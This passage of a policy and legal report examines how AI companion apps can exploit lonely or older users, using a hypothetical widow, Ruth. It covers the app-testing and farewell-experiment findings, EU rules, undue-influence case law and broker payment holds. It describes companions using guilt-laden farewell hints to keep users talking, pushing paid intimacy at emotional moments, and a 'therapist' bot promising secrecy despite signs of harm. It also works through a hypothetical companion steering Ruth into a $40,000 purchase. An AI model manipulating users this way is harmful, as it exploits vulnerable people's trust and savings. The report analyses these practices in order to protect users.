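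Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages that all the manipulative answers produced, but enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations. In 75% of them the user repeated that they wanted to go, and in 43% the user was polite about it, including one who reassured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

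In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. This kind of manipulation evidently doesn't need a bond, but ten extra minutes is a poor guide to what 14 months would do. Guilt had no detectable effect, as the researchers had expected among people who had only just met the chatbot, but Ruth might feel very guilty about leaving a companion that said it needed her.

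Participants' average age was between 42 and 46 in each of the three experiments, and De Freitas and colleagues gave no separate results for older people. They also excluded anyone who failed simple questions, such as what the chatbot was called, which would tend to remove people with serious memory problems. They measured time and messages, so the results don't show whether a companion could extract money in the same way.

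Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose, and it sold no premium features at the time of the audit. With only one such app, we can't tell whether it behaves this way because of the company's purpose, the lack of premium features or a line in the model's instructions.

### Paying for intimacy

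The clearest evidence of emotional selling comes from a 2026 report by DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at the French university SciencesPo, and BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations. Over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026, testers posed as three invented users. "Mark" wanted a girlfriend and used Replika. "Maya" was in an abusive relationship and talked to a "therapist" character on Character.AI. "Anna", a minor, used My AI, the chatbot built into Snapchat.

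Replika offered only the role of friend for free. Mark would have had to pay to make the character his girlfriend or wife, or to receive selfies and voice messages. But the free "friend" soon flirted with him, arranged imaginary dates and helped invent a hotel stay. As the conversations became more emotional or sexual, the app increasingly prompted him to subscribe. The character seemed to have no access to these prompts, so it could stay affectionate while the app displayed requests for money. Replika also awarded points for every message, with more for longer and bolder ones.

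The companion was more careful about finance than about health. It kept repeating that its financial information was not professional advice, and it told Mark little that he couldn't have found with a web search. But it recommended particular brands of supplements and even medicines.

Character.AI put less pressure on Maya to pay, but it emailed her when she stopped visiting. Its "therapist" promised to keep her secrets despite signs of serious harm, and presented itself as adequate support instead of referring her to someone who could help. My AI behaved best. It did not push its premium service when Anna was vulnerable, and it referred her to trusted adults and crisis services, though it sometimes ended the conversation abruptly while she was still distressed.

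The testers improvised their conversations and tried each app with only one persona, so their results aren't a fair basis for ranking the apps. None of the personas was old, but Replika's sales method would need little adjustment for an older user. A widower who must pay to hear the voice of the "friend" he writes to every night is getting much the same offer as Mark.

### Advertising in chatbots

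Advertising has spread quickly through ChatGPT, which some people use for company. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put income from ads at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, less than 200 days after their launch. By 21 October, the ad system covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The ads help pay for the free version. Some companion apps carry ads too, and PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai did so at the time of the farewell audit.

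OpenAI says that it labels new visual ads clearly and that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company also checks whether a conversation is suitable for ads, which helps keep them out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts. A labelled ad beside an answer is much less dangerous to Ruth than a companion that recommends the product in its own familiar voice, as in version C.

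Even so, the context may be hard to judge. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the system that chooses the ads interprets what a user wants over several turns of conversation. Ruth's vulnerability should be fairly easy to spot while she is writing about her husband's death. Half an hour later she might ask what to do with his pension, which looks like an ordinary question about money, and a financial advertiser would pay well to appear beside it. Nobody seems to have tested publicly whether the check would still flag her as vulnerable, or whether attached users respond to ads more than other people do.

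### When the companion changes or disappears

A vendor can also alter or withdraw the companion, and attached users have little say. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role play. Fraser and colleagues describe a similar sense of loss after Replika tried to deal with overdependence, so a vendor can hurt attached users even when it is trying to protect them.

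Their grief also gives the company leverage. If it knows how much Ruth would miss her companion, it could raise the price sharply or start charging to preserve the companion's memories of her. This report has no documented case of this, but a company could do it just by changing its prices.

If the company is sold, Ruth may end up dealing with a different company from the one she chose to confide in. The sale could include her conversations. The buyer would also get the companion's voice and Ruth's trust, and might plan to make money from advertising instead of subscriptions. If the company closed instead, Ruth would lose her companion and would probably be receptive to any stranger who offered to bring it back.

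Fraser and colleagues criticise companion vendors for making major changes abruptly, and want them to introduce restrictions gradually and with proper notice. Ruth could easily forget such a notice and then wonder every morning why her companion sounds different, so it should also go to someone she has chosen.

### What the EU bans, and what falls short

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. The ban applies only when all of these conditions hold:

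- A company or other organisation puts the system on the market, into service or to use.
- The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
- It materially distorts the person's behaviour, or has that aim.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The company need not have intended any of this, which matters if pursuing an engagement target can lead to manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of AI that targets older people with unnecessary insurance, expensive medical treatments or deceptive investments, costing them a significant part of their savings. Version C might well qualify if Ruth lived in the EU, because the vendor would have steered an 82-year-old woman with memory loss into spending 13% of her savings. A regulator would still need to show that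 the companion had exploited her age or impairment, since selling to older people is legal.

The Act doesn't set an amount above which harm is significant. The Commission looks at how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A loss that a 40-year-old could earn back might therefore count as significant for Ruth.

Most of what researchers have seen companion apps do probably wouldn't meet the ban's threshold of significant harm. Keeping someone talking for another 82 seconds is hardly significant harm, and neither is selling them a month's subscription at an emotional moment. The Commission says the ban does not cover a companion that seems human and keeps users engaged, provided it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Personalised advertising is also allowed unless it manipulates people or exploits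 their vulnerabilities in harmful ways. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this ban, because anyone can be lonely. Exploiting it could breach a related ban on manipulative techniques, but that ban has the same harm threshold.

The DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC object that the threshold in effect permits manipulation up to a point. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will prevent harm that builds up over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. Krook writes mainly about therapy chatbots, but the argument applies equally to companions. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can accumulate, but such harm is hard to prove when each conversation looks harmless.

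EU consumer law may cover some of the less harmful cases, since it forbids misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the line between permitted and prohibited practices could also change. China takes a more direct approach by banning emotional manipulation.

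### Should vendors owe users a duty of care?

Fraser and colleagues think that rules against particular harms will never be enough. Laws in New York and California, for example, mainly require vendors to remind users that they are talking to AI and to respond when someone mentions suicide. Neither requirement would stop the sale in version C. Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care, requiring vendors to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. In many areas of law, those who benefit from the reliance of weaker people owe them something in return. They argue that companion vendors invite reliance and profit from it, so they should have to look after the people who rely on them.

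Under such a duty, the vendor in Ruth's case would have to explain why recommending a $40,000 product to her was reasonable, given everything she had told it. Showing that it had displayed the right label wouldn't be enough.

Fraser and colleagues expect vendors to object that they couldn't know in advance what the duty required. They cite a discouraging precedent in Britain, which set out to create a broad duty for online platforms but ended up with a list of fairly specific rules that shield any company that follows them. They suggest limiting the duty through established legal ideas such as reasonableness, with guidance written jointly by regulators and industry. Following the guidance would help a vendor but would not automatically clear it. They leave the details to later work, and the words "best interests" will need the most attention. Taken literally, the phrase would rule out much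 advertising, because advertisers rarely pay to promote what is best for the viewer.

Vendors can also reply that persuasion is ordinary commerce, and that plenty of customers buy from salespeople because they like them. The Commission accepts that persuasion is lawful when it is open and leaves people free to decide. This argument works well for a clearly labelled offer, but it is a poor defence of version C if Ruth thinks she is hearing a friend's opinion and doesn't know that a partner company is paying for it. The companion has also listened to her worries every day for 14 months, which few salespeople have done with a customer.

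A stronger reply is that some attachment makes the product worth having. Fraser and colleagues agree that bonds with chatbots are not inherently unhealthy, and say that companions often complement human relationships. If vendors saw every sign of affection as a legal risk, they might make Ruth's companion colder and take away much of the comfort it gives her.

But a vendor can let Ruth grow attached without using the attachment against her. The farewell experiments suggest checking whether she stays because she enjoys the conversation. People stayed after a manipulative answer, but they didn't enjoy the conversation more. A companion that kept Ruth talking because she liked its company would be much easier to defend than one that kept her by hinting at a secret. By the same test, charging her a fair monthly price for a companion she enjoys is no more exploitative than charging her for a telephone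 line.

### Dementia

All of this assumes a user who can weigh an offer and remember what she decided. Ruth's memory loss is mild. If it became dementia, her consent would mean less each year, while her companion would still keep a record of everything. She might refuse an offer on Monday and hear it again on Tuesday as if for the first time. A system trained to increase sales could try different wording and different hours until she agreed, even if nobody at the company had planned it. The hint that it has one more thing to say might work on her every night. No experiment described here has tested any of this, and ethics committees would rightly hesitate to approve one that did.

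The EU ban probably covers exploiting people with dementia, because its definition of disability includes long-term mental and intellectual impairments. The Commission also counts cumulative effects, so a long series of small purchases could fall under the ban even if a single purchase would not. But someone would have to notice the series, and a user who has forgotten the purchases won't complain.

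The DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC ask whether a person in distress, or under constant manipulation, can validly consent to a companion's use of their data. The question is harder when the person no longer remembers that the companion is software. A relative with legal authority could decide for that person, but the relative may be a nephew who hopes to inherit, or a tired daughter grateful for anything that keeps her mother occupied.

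Once a vendor has reason to think a user's judgement is failing, it could stop selling through the companion but keep providing conversation. This would be better than taking the companion away, which would avoid these risks but might leave a person with dementia grieving for it without understanding where it had gone. Enjoying a conversation about the 1950s takes far less mental capacity than judging an investment. Some vendors would find it hard to claim they hadn't noticed a user's decline, since ElliQ's software, for example, already looks for such changes.

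## Legal tests for undue influence applied to a companion AI

Ruth's mild memory loss probably doesn't make her legally incapable of spending her money. A court might still undo the $40,000 transfer if it found that someone had obtained it by undue influence, which is persuasion that overcomes a person's free will. Ruth could bring this claim herself, without waiting for a regulator to enforce a rule like the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerable people. But judges developed the doctrine in cases about relatives, clergy, carers and lovers. No court appears to have ruled on undue influence by an AI, so her lawyers would have to argue from those earlier cases.

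### Fraud, duress and incapacity

The case of a California schoolteacher shows where undue influence begins. Donald Odorizzi resigned in June 1964, the day after police arrested him on charges of homosexual activity. By his account, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. They told him that they had his best interests at heart, that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would fire him and publicise the arrest if he didn't resign at once. The charges were later dismissed, and he sued to get his job back.

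In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), the California Court of Appeal rejected most of Odorizzi's arguments. Duress requires an unlawful act or threat, and the officials had a legal duty to start suspension proceedings. Fraud requires knowingly misstating or hiding an important fact, intending the victim to rely on it, and Odorizzi hadn't alleged enough to show that. He hadn't misunderstood the facts either. But the court let his claim of undue influence go ahead, without deciding whether his account was true. It described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment".

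The victim need not lack legal capacity either. A weakened state of mind is enough if someone puts excessive pressure on the person, and the court said that age, physical condition or emotional anguish could cause that weakness. Ruth could therefore be competent to make a contract and still have a claim.

In versions A and B, she would probably have a simpler claim for fraud, because a criminal or a relative has deceived her about who is speaking. Version C may involve no lie, so undue influence might be one of her better arguments unless the vendor hid something important, such as a payment from its partner.

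### California's four factors

California adopted a new definition in 2014, which applies both to the financial abuse of older people and to disputes over inheritance. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, section 15610.70 defines undue influence as "excessive persuasion" that overcomes someone's free will and leads to an unfair result. A court must consider four factors:

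- **The victim's vulnerability.** Relevant evidence includes age, illness, impaired thinking, distress, isolation and dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known about them.
- **The influencer's apparent authority.** This could come from being a relative, care provider, lawyer, spiritual adviser or expert.
- **The tactics used.** Examples are controlling the victim's contacts or access to information, using affection or intimidation, and making changes hastily or in secret.
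- **The fairness of the result.** The court can look at the cost to the victim, what they had previously intended, what they received in return, and whether the change suits the length and nature of the relationship.

An unfair result is not enough by itself. If Ruth simply made a terrible investment, she could not recover the money under this test.

The list suits companion AI surprisingly well for a law of its age, because it counts isolation and dependency as vulnerabilities and both affection and intimidation as possible tactics. Lake County News notes that before 2014, claimants often had to prove that someone had abused a confidential relationship, one in which the victim trusted and confided in them. Under the new definition, Ruth could cite the companion's affectionate manner as evidence without first establishing what kind of relationship she had with it.

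The definition of undue influence in *Cal. Prob. Code § 86* (2013) supplements earlier case law without replacing it. Courts still use a definition from 1872 in contract disputes (Quinn and Heisler, 2019, *Undue Influence*). In version C, Ruth might therefore use the 1872 definition to cancel her purchase and the 2013 definition to sue for financial abuse.

### Signs of excessive pressure

The statute doesn't say how much persuasion is too much. In Odorizzi's case, the court listed seven signs that often accompany excessive pressure:

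- The discussion takes place at an unusual or inappropriate time.
- The parties complete the deal in an unusual place.
- The persuader insists on finishing at once.
- The persuader dwells on the terrible consequences of delay.
- Several people work on one person.
- That person has no outside adviser.
- The persuader says there is no time to consult a lawyer or financial adviser.

No single sign is decisive, but several together may show that the persuasion was excessive. The court cited a Michigan case in which an estate agent and four other people woke a landowner at one in the morning to get her to sign a commission agreement. The agent told her the deal would fall through if she waited until daylight. Michigan's Supreme Court held the agreement invalid.

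A companion AI doesn't have to rush anyone like this. Ruth talks to hers at home every day, often late at night, so neither the time nor the place would seem unusual. The companion alone could bring up the same investment for months without setting a deadline. The only sign clearly present might be that she has no outside adviser, and the companion wouldn't have to drive anyone away, because she already lives alone.

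That would not necessarily defeat her claim. The court also mentioned cases in which someone constantly pestered a senile husband or persistently nagged an elderly spouse. A companion that brings up the same product every evening looks more like those cases than like the midnight visit. Under California's four factors, a court can also consider dependency and affection even when nobody rushed the victim.

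### How trust can shift the burden of proof

Someone who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it. This is difficult when the persuasion happened in private and the victim's memory is poor, so courts sometimes infer undue influence from the surrounding facts.

The leading English case on undue influence is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), a House of Lords decision about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls said that a claimant normally needs to show that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then produce evidence that she acted freely, or the court may infer that they abused her trust. The worse the transaction is for her, the more convincing the other party's explanation has to be.

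The requirement that the transaction call for an explanation goes back to *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard had joined a Protestant sisterhood, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given railway stock to its superior, Miss Skinner. Lord Justice Lindley said that a small gift to a trusted person needs no defence, but that the recipient must justify a gift too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives. Lord Nicholls considered this limit essential because without it courts would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent.

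In some relationships, such as those between parent and child, solicitor and client, or doctor and patient, English courts presume influence without proof that the weaker party trusted the stronger one. The claimant must still show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Courts do not apply this presumption to marriage, because there is nothing odd about giving a large sum to a husband or wife.

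American courts use a similar method in disputes over wills. Most states shift the burden once a challenger proves a confidential relationship and suspicious circumstances, according to law professors David Horton and Reid Weisbord in the ACTEC Foundation's *The New Undue Influence*. California also has presumptions against gifts in wills and trusts to certain people, including paid carers and the lawyers who drafted the documents. A carer who inherits from a dependent client therefore has to show that the gift was genuine.

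That presumption probably wouldn't help Ruth in version C, because she bought a product rather than leaving a bequest. It could matter if she left money to the vendor, but a court would first have to decide that a company supplying a companion counts as a carer. That argument would be stronger if the companion reminded her to take her medication and reported on her health than if it only chatted about the 1950s.

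### Infatuation and a false crisis

Ruth's lawyers could also point to an Australian case about a man who was neither old nor impaired. Australian Contract Law's *Louth v Diprose* describes Louis Diprose, a solicitor who was infatuated with Carol Louth. He wrote her love poems, paid some of her bills and proposed, but she turned him down. In 1985 she told him that she was about to lose her home and would kill herself if she did. In fact, her brother-in-law, who owned the house, had only suggested that she couldn't count on living there forever. Diprose bought it for $58,000 and, at her insistence, put it in her name. About three years later they quarrelled, and he asked for it back.

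The High Court of Australia ruled for Diprose in 1992, with one judge dissenting. It relied on unconscionable conduct, a doctrine related to undue influence that focuses on how the stronger party exploited the weaker one's disadvantage. Justice Deane stressed that Louth had deliberately used Diprose's feelings and a false crisis to get the house, and had not merely accepted an imprudent gift from a man in love.

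*Louth v Diprose* suggests that emotional dependence can be a serious disadvantage even for someone who understands property law. A companion could create a similar crisis by telling Ruth that it would disappear unless she bought the partner's product. But if she were merely fond of the companion and bought something it recommended, the case would help her much less, because attachment was only part of why Diprose won.

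Justice Toohey, who dissented, thought Diprose had known what he was doing. Louth had been clear that she didn't return his feelings, buying the house had been his idea, and as a solicitor he must have understood the consequences. A vendor could make a similar argument about a user who knows her companion is software and keeps using it.

### The three versions of Ruth's case

The table applies California's four factors and the English presumption to the three versions. The version B entries cover the case where her nephew controls her account. A stranger who had hijacked it would be in much the same position as the criminal in version A.

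| | A: a criminal imitates the companion | B: her nephew steers the companion | C: the vendor promotes a partner's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Strong, if he knew or should have known about it | Strong, and he knows her well | Strong, and the vendor has 14 months of conversations |
| Apparent authority | Borrowed from the companion | He is a relative, but she doesn't know he is speaking | Depends on whether the companion acts as an adviser or carer |
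| Tactics | Affection and deception | Affection, secrecy and control over what she hears | Affection, and perhaps repetition |
| Fairness of the result | She gets nothing | Depends on who got the money and what she had planned | Depends on the product and its price |
| English presumption | Hardly needed, because fraud is easier to show | Likely, if she trusted him with her finances and he got the money | Uncertain |

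Ruth's vulnerability is much the same in all three versions, which differ mostly in how the persuader behaved and what Ruth got for her money.

Version B would be a fairly conventional case once the nephew's role came to light. English courts do not presume influence between an aunt and her nephew, so Ruth would have to prove that she relied on him. If he handled her bills and then received $40,000, he would have a lot to explain. Evidence that she had always meant to leave him the money could make the result look fairer, but it would not explain why he had spoken to her through the companion instead of asking her himself.

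Version C is harder to predict because both tests take the transaction into account, so a court could not judge it from the chat transcript alone. If the companion recommended a suitable annuity at a normal price, Ruth might have bought it partly out of affection, but the result would be hard to call unfair, and an English court might see nothing that needed explaining. The same conversation would look very different if the product paid the vendor a large commission and locked up her money until she was 97.

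### Who is the influencer when the persuader is software?

A companion can't own money or pay damages, so Ruth would have to sue the person or company behind it. Two rulings suggest that a company would struggle to blame the chatbot. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he qualified for a special fare. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a German appeal court in Hamm has since rejected a medical practice's defence that the chatbot on its website was a third party.

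Both rulings concern false statements to customers, so neither shows that a company is responsible when a chatbot overcomes someone's will by saying true things. Still, if a company is responsible for a chatbot's mistake about a fare, it would be odd if it were not responsible for the same chatbot's sales talk.

Intention is a harder problem, because the vendor may never have told the companion to exploit Ruth. *Louth v Diprose* would fit that situation poorly, since the judges emphasised Louth's knowledge and deliberate manipulation. California's test is more helpful to Ruth because a court can consider what the influencer should have known. A vendor that stores every conversation would struggle to argue that it could not have known she was 82, isolated and forgetful.

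A vendor might also argue that it didn't create the companion's character. Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law* points out that Section 230, an American law that limits technology companies' liability for material from third parties, might protect platforms whose users design their own characters. That defence would be weaker for a companion the company designed itself, and courts have not settled how the law applies to AI-generated text.

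Some pending claims are closer to the question of influence. Fortune (2025) reported that the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, had sued OpenAI and Microsoft. They allege that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (March 2026) described a suit by the insurer Nippon Life, which alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman to breach a settlement. These allegations are unproven, and neither case is about a user who gave away money. Still, the cases may lead courts to consider when a chatbot's maker is responsible for what a user does after talking to it.

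### Can a vendor hold a position of trust?

The English presumption would help Ruth most if a court accepted that she had placed her trust in the vendor. The vendor could compare itself to a bank, which Lord Nicholls said doesn't normally have this kind of relationship with a customer, although it can in exceptional cases. If the companion had repeatedly told Ruth that it was not a financial adviser, as Replika's did in the DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tests, she would also find it harder to show that she relied on it to look after her money.

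But Lord Nicholls also said that courts should look at how much trust one party placed in the other, not at the type of relationship. If Ruth has asked her companion about every bill for a year and usually done what it suggested, it has become her financial adviser in practice. The vendor might reply that she trusted the companion, not the company. That reply seems weak, because the company decides how the companion behaves and makes money from her reliance on it.

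An older user might not need to prove a relationship of trust. The English doctrine also covers the exploitation of vulnerable people, and the court in Odorizzi's case said no confidential relationship is necessary when someone takes unfair advantage of another person's weakness or distress. I therefore expect that a vendor would lose if the evidence of exploitation was strong, even if the court accepted that the vendor was only a seller.

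The vendor would probably also point out that it told Ruth she was talking to an AI. That would help against an accusation of fraud, but it has little to do with whether she acted freely. Lord Nicholls said that courts take a solicitor's advice into account, but that it doesn't always rebut the presumption, because a person can fully understand a gift and still make it under someone's influence. Since even independent legal advice may not be enough, a label saying "AI" is very unlikely to be.

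It would be more useful to tell Ruth who was paying for the recommendation. The court in Odorizzi's case said the school district could have acted fairly by meeting him in office hours, explaining his options, and letting him consult a lawyer and sleep on it. A vendor that took similar steps before selling Ruth anything expensive would have a much better defence than one that relied on a label.

### Getting the money back

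A successful claim may still not recover the $40,000. In version A, the criminal has probably vanished, and a judgment against an unknown person is worth very little. In version B, the nephew is easy to find but may have spent the money. In Miss Allcard's case, the court accepted that she had been under undue influence when she made her gifts, but she had waited too long after leaving the sisterhood to claim them back. Even if she had sued in time, she could have recovered only what was left after Miss Skinner had spent some of the money as Miss Allcard wished.

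Ruth's prospects are best in version C, because the vendor and its partner are companies with assets. The partner might hold the $40,000 but deny influencing anybody, while the vendor might deny ever having the money. California's financial abuse law partly deals with this. The Dolan Law Firm says it covers any person or entity that takes an older person's property by undue influence, or helps to take it, if they knew or should have known that this was likely to be harmful. A vendor that earned a commission might therefore be liable even though the payment went to its partner.

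A third party can lose its rights by ignoring an obvious risk. In the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025), a woman had agreed to a joint mortgage of £384,000 under her partner's undue influence. The bank knew that £39,500 of the loan was meant to pay off his car loan and credit card. The court held unanimously that this should have alerted the bank to possible undue influence. When more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan pays one borrower's debts, the lender must take set steps to make sure the other borrower understands the risk. If it doesn't, a borrower who was unduly influenced can have the mortgage set aside.

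This rule might protect Ruth if her nephew used the companion to persuade her to borrow against her home to pay his debts. It would not cover an ordinary transfer from her savings, because the bank would only be carrying out her instruction.

### How real cases end

Few claims of undue influence reach a verdict. Horton and Weisbord examined 6,817 probate and trust matters from two California counties and found 175 that involved undue influence. They wanted to know whether the state's newer laws had made a difference. Those laws include presumptions about carers, claims for elder abuse, and double damages plus legal fees when someone acted in bad faith. Suing can cost more than the victim stands to recover, so lawmakers hoped larger awards would make more cases worth bringing.

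Only nine of the 175 cases went to a verdict. Judges sitting without a jury decided eight of them, all in favor of the alleged wrongdoer. The claimant won the ninth, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Nobody in the sample recovered double damages or legal fees under the newer laws.

Another 121 cases settled. In the 57 settlements whose terms the researchers could see, claimants who used only the traditional rules received an average of 31.5% of what they would have won at trial, while those who also invoked the newer laws received 51.9%. The threat of a larger award apparently helps claimants negotiate better settlements, even if no court ever grants one.

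The laws may account for only part of the difference. Lawyers may be more likely to allege elder abuse when they already have good evidence, and those cases would settle for more anyway. The cases were also mostly about inheritance, where the person who could best explain the gift is usually dead. Ruth would be alive to testify, although her memory might be unreliable.

She could also have better evidence than most claimants. Families rarely have a record of what a carer said, but a companion's vendor may have a full transcript. Huntington makes this point about emotional abuse, which is often hard to prove between humans because it happens in private. To use this evidence, she would need to get the records from the vendor before anyone deleted them, and in version C the vendor would be the company she was suing.

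### What family law could add

Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, thinks courts and lawmakers should look beyond the rules for products and services and borrow principles that courts already use for close relationships. Users experience a companion as a relationship, and family law has long dealt with the ways attachment makes people vulnerable. Huntington does not claim that a chatbot is like a spouse, or that users should be able to sue it under family law.

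One of these is about power. Family law sometimes intervenes because leaving a couple or a family alone would favour whoever already has more money or control. Huntington argues that, similarly, not regulating companion AI leaves power with the technology companies. In version C, the vendor knows almost everything about Ruth's fears and finances, while she knows very little about how it chooses what to recommend. A court that took this imbalance seriously might be more willing to ask the vendor for an explanation.

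Another principle distinguishes private help from commercial services. Anyone may comfort a friend, but a person who sells therapy needs a licence. Huntington applies this principle to therapy bots, and it could be extended to financial advice. A company that sells Ruth investment advice through a companion might reasonably have to meet the standards for financial advisers, even though her neighbour can tell her which investment sounds sensible.

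The analogy has limits, some of which Huntington acknowledges. Family law mostly leaves friendships alone, and many users would describe their companion as a friend. Family law also gives adults more freedom than children, so Huntington suggests that warnings and other light measures may be more suitable for adults. That approach doesn't fit Ruth very well. As an adult, she has every right to make her own choices, but she could forget a warning by the next morning. Huntington also raises open questions about older people in *The Impact of AI Companions on Family Law* (2026), including how standards for elder neglect should change when robots provide care.

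### Too late, or against her wishes

The law of undue influence is a poor safeguard for anyone who cannot afford to lose the money first, because a court usually reviews a transaction after it is complete. By the time it does, Ruth may have spent months without her savings. She would also have to realise that something was wrong, find a lawyer and persuade people that her memory of the conversations was reliable.

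The doctrine can also override what a person wanted. Suppose Ruth understood the price and gave $40,000 to keep her companion running because it was the best company she had. After her death, a disappointed relative could argue that her affection was dependency and that her choice proved she had lost her judgement. Critics have long accused courts of treating gifts to unconventional partners, such as same-sex spouses, as less natural than gifts to family. Horton and Weisbord found no sign of this in their cases, where relatives fared no better than other claimants. But none of those cases is reported to have involved a chatbot, and a judge might well find a gift to a chatbot company less natural than any of the gifts in those cases.

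Courts try to leave people free to make bad decisions. In Odorizzi's case, the judges said that a woman who buys an unfashionable dress on impulse can't return it just because the saleswoman was persuasive. Courts can also grant partial relief. In *Bridgewater v Leahy* (1998), the High Court of Australia set aside a deed that forgave a debt, but on condition that the other side received an allowance. A court in Ruth's case might similarly let the vendor keep a fair price for the companionship she had enjoyed and order it to return the rest.

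Courts can sometimes act before the money is gone. California Courts (2024) describes a growing number of petitions for conservatorship, in which a court appoints someone to manage the affairs of a person who can't. Judges in these cases may have to deal with undue influence that is still happening or about to start. A conservator could stop Ruth from sending the $40,000, but Ruth might also lose control of her other $270,000. Delaying only the suspicious payment would intrude on her much less, and her bank may be able to do that without going to court.

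## How banks and brokers stop suspicious payments

A bank or broker may be able to stop Ruth's $40,000 before it leaves her account. If she keeps the money with a broker, national rules let the firm hold the payment for up to 55 business days, or about 11 weeks. If she keeps it in a bank, the length of any hold depends mostly on state law. Either way, an employee has to notice that the payment is odd, because the firm has no access to the conversation that led to it.

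The national rules come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a not-for-profit organisation that regulates American brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA and reviews changes to its rules.

### Someone for the firm to call

FINRA's Rule 4512 requires a broker opening an account for an ordinary customer to make a reasonable effort to get the name of a trusted contact. The firm may call this person if it suspects exploitation, or if the customer stops answering or seems to be losing their judgement. The contact gains no power to trade, withdraw money or make decisions, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02*, published in January 2026. Ruth could therefore choose her niece in advance as a guardian, in the sense used in routine activity theory, without giving her any control over the account.

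In a 2024 survey by FINRA's charitable foundation, 53% of investors said they had not named a trusted contact, while 42% said they had, up from 38% in 2021. Of those without one, 49% were willing to name somebody and 81% didn't remember a firm ever asking. Firms have probably asked more often than that, since people forget forms. Still, the figures suggest that much of the shortfall exists because firms don't ask clearly or often enough. If everyone who was willing named a contact, the share with one would rise to about two-thirds.

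The most isolated customers would gain most from a trusted contact, but they are the least likely to have a suitable one. Improving how banks and brokers ask for a contact won't help a customer who has nobody to name.

### When a broker may refuse to pay

Rule 2165 lets a broker place a temporary hold on a payment or trade if it reasonably believes that someone has financially exploited the customer, is doing so, or has tried or will try to. The rule covers everyone aged 65 or over, as well as younger adults if the broker reasonably believes that an impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. Ruth qualifies by age alone, so her broker doesn't have to assess her memory.

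The rule defines exploitation to include gaining control of someone's money through deception, intimidation or undue influence. A broker can act on just a reasonable belief that this is happening, perhaps years before a court would examine it.

Holds originally applied only to money or securities leaving an account. In its 2021 *Proposed Rule Change to Amend Rule 2165 (Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults)*, FINRA sought to extend them to trades, which the current rule covers. If Ruth had to sell funds to make the payment, stopping only the payment would leave her with $40,000 in cash and perhaps a tax bill for a sale she made under pressure.

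The rule allows brokers to delay a customer's instruction but does not require them to. It is a safe harbour, which means that a firm that meets its conditions does not breach certain other FINRA rules by delaying. A firm that doesn't want to upset a good customer can still let a suspicious payment go through.

### Ruth's transfer, day by day

Suppose Ruth calls her broker and asks to sell $40,000 of a fund and send the money to a company she has never paid before. The employee asks how she heard about the company. She says a friend she talks to every evening recommended it, then adds that the friend is a computer. Under the rule, only people in supervisory, compliance or legal jobs can decide to place a hold, so the employee passes the call to one of them.

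| Business day | What happens | What the broker needs to continue the hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The broker holds the sale and the payment, and starts an internal review | A reasonable belief that someone is exploiting Ruth |
| 2 | This is the deadline for telling Ruth and her trusted contact about the hold and the reason for it | – |
| 15 | The first period ends | A review that supports the belief, which allows 10 more days |
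| 25 | The second period ends | A report to a state regulator, state agency or court, and a continuing belief, which together allow 30 more days |
| 55 | The hold ends | A request from a state agency, or an order from a court |

The first two days may matter most, because that is when another person gets involved. If Ruth has named her niece, the niece can visit and ask to see the companion. In version A, she might find that the message came from a copy of the app. In version B, she might be the first person other than the nephew to look at the settings.

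In version C, the niece and the broker would find a real company selling a real product. By day 15, the broker would have to decide whether a companion's affectionate recommendation is undue influence or just salesmanship. The broker would not have the transcript unless Ruth or the vendor supplied it. Many brokers would probably release the money.

Ruth can still pay her bills during the hold. FINRA's existing guidance lets a broker flag a whole account instead of a single payment, but only if the broker lets legitimate payments through. The broker can't rely on the safe harbour if it blocks a payment it has no reason to suspect.

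Nothing in the rule interrupts the companion, however. A hold of 55 business days would give it about 77 more evenings with Ruth.

### The changes before the SEC

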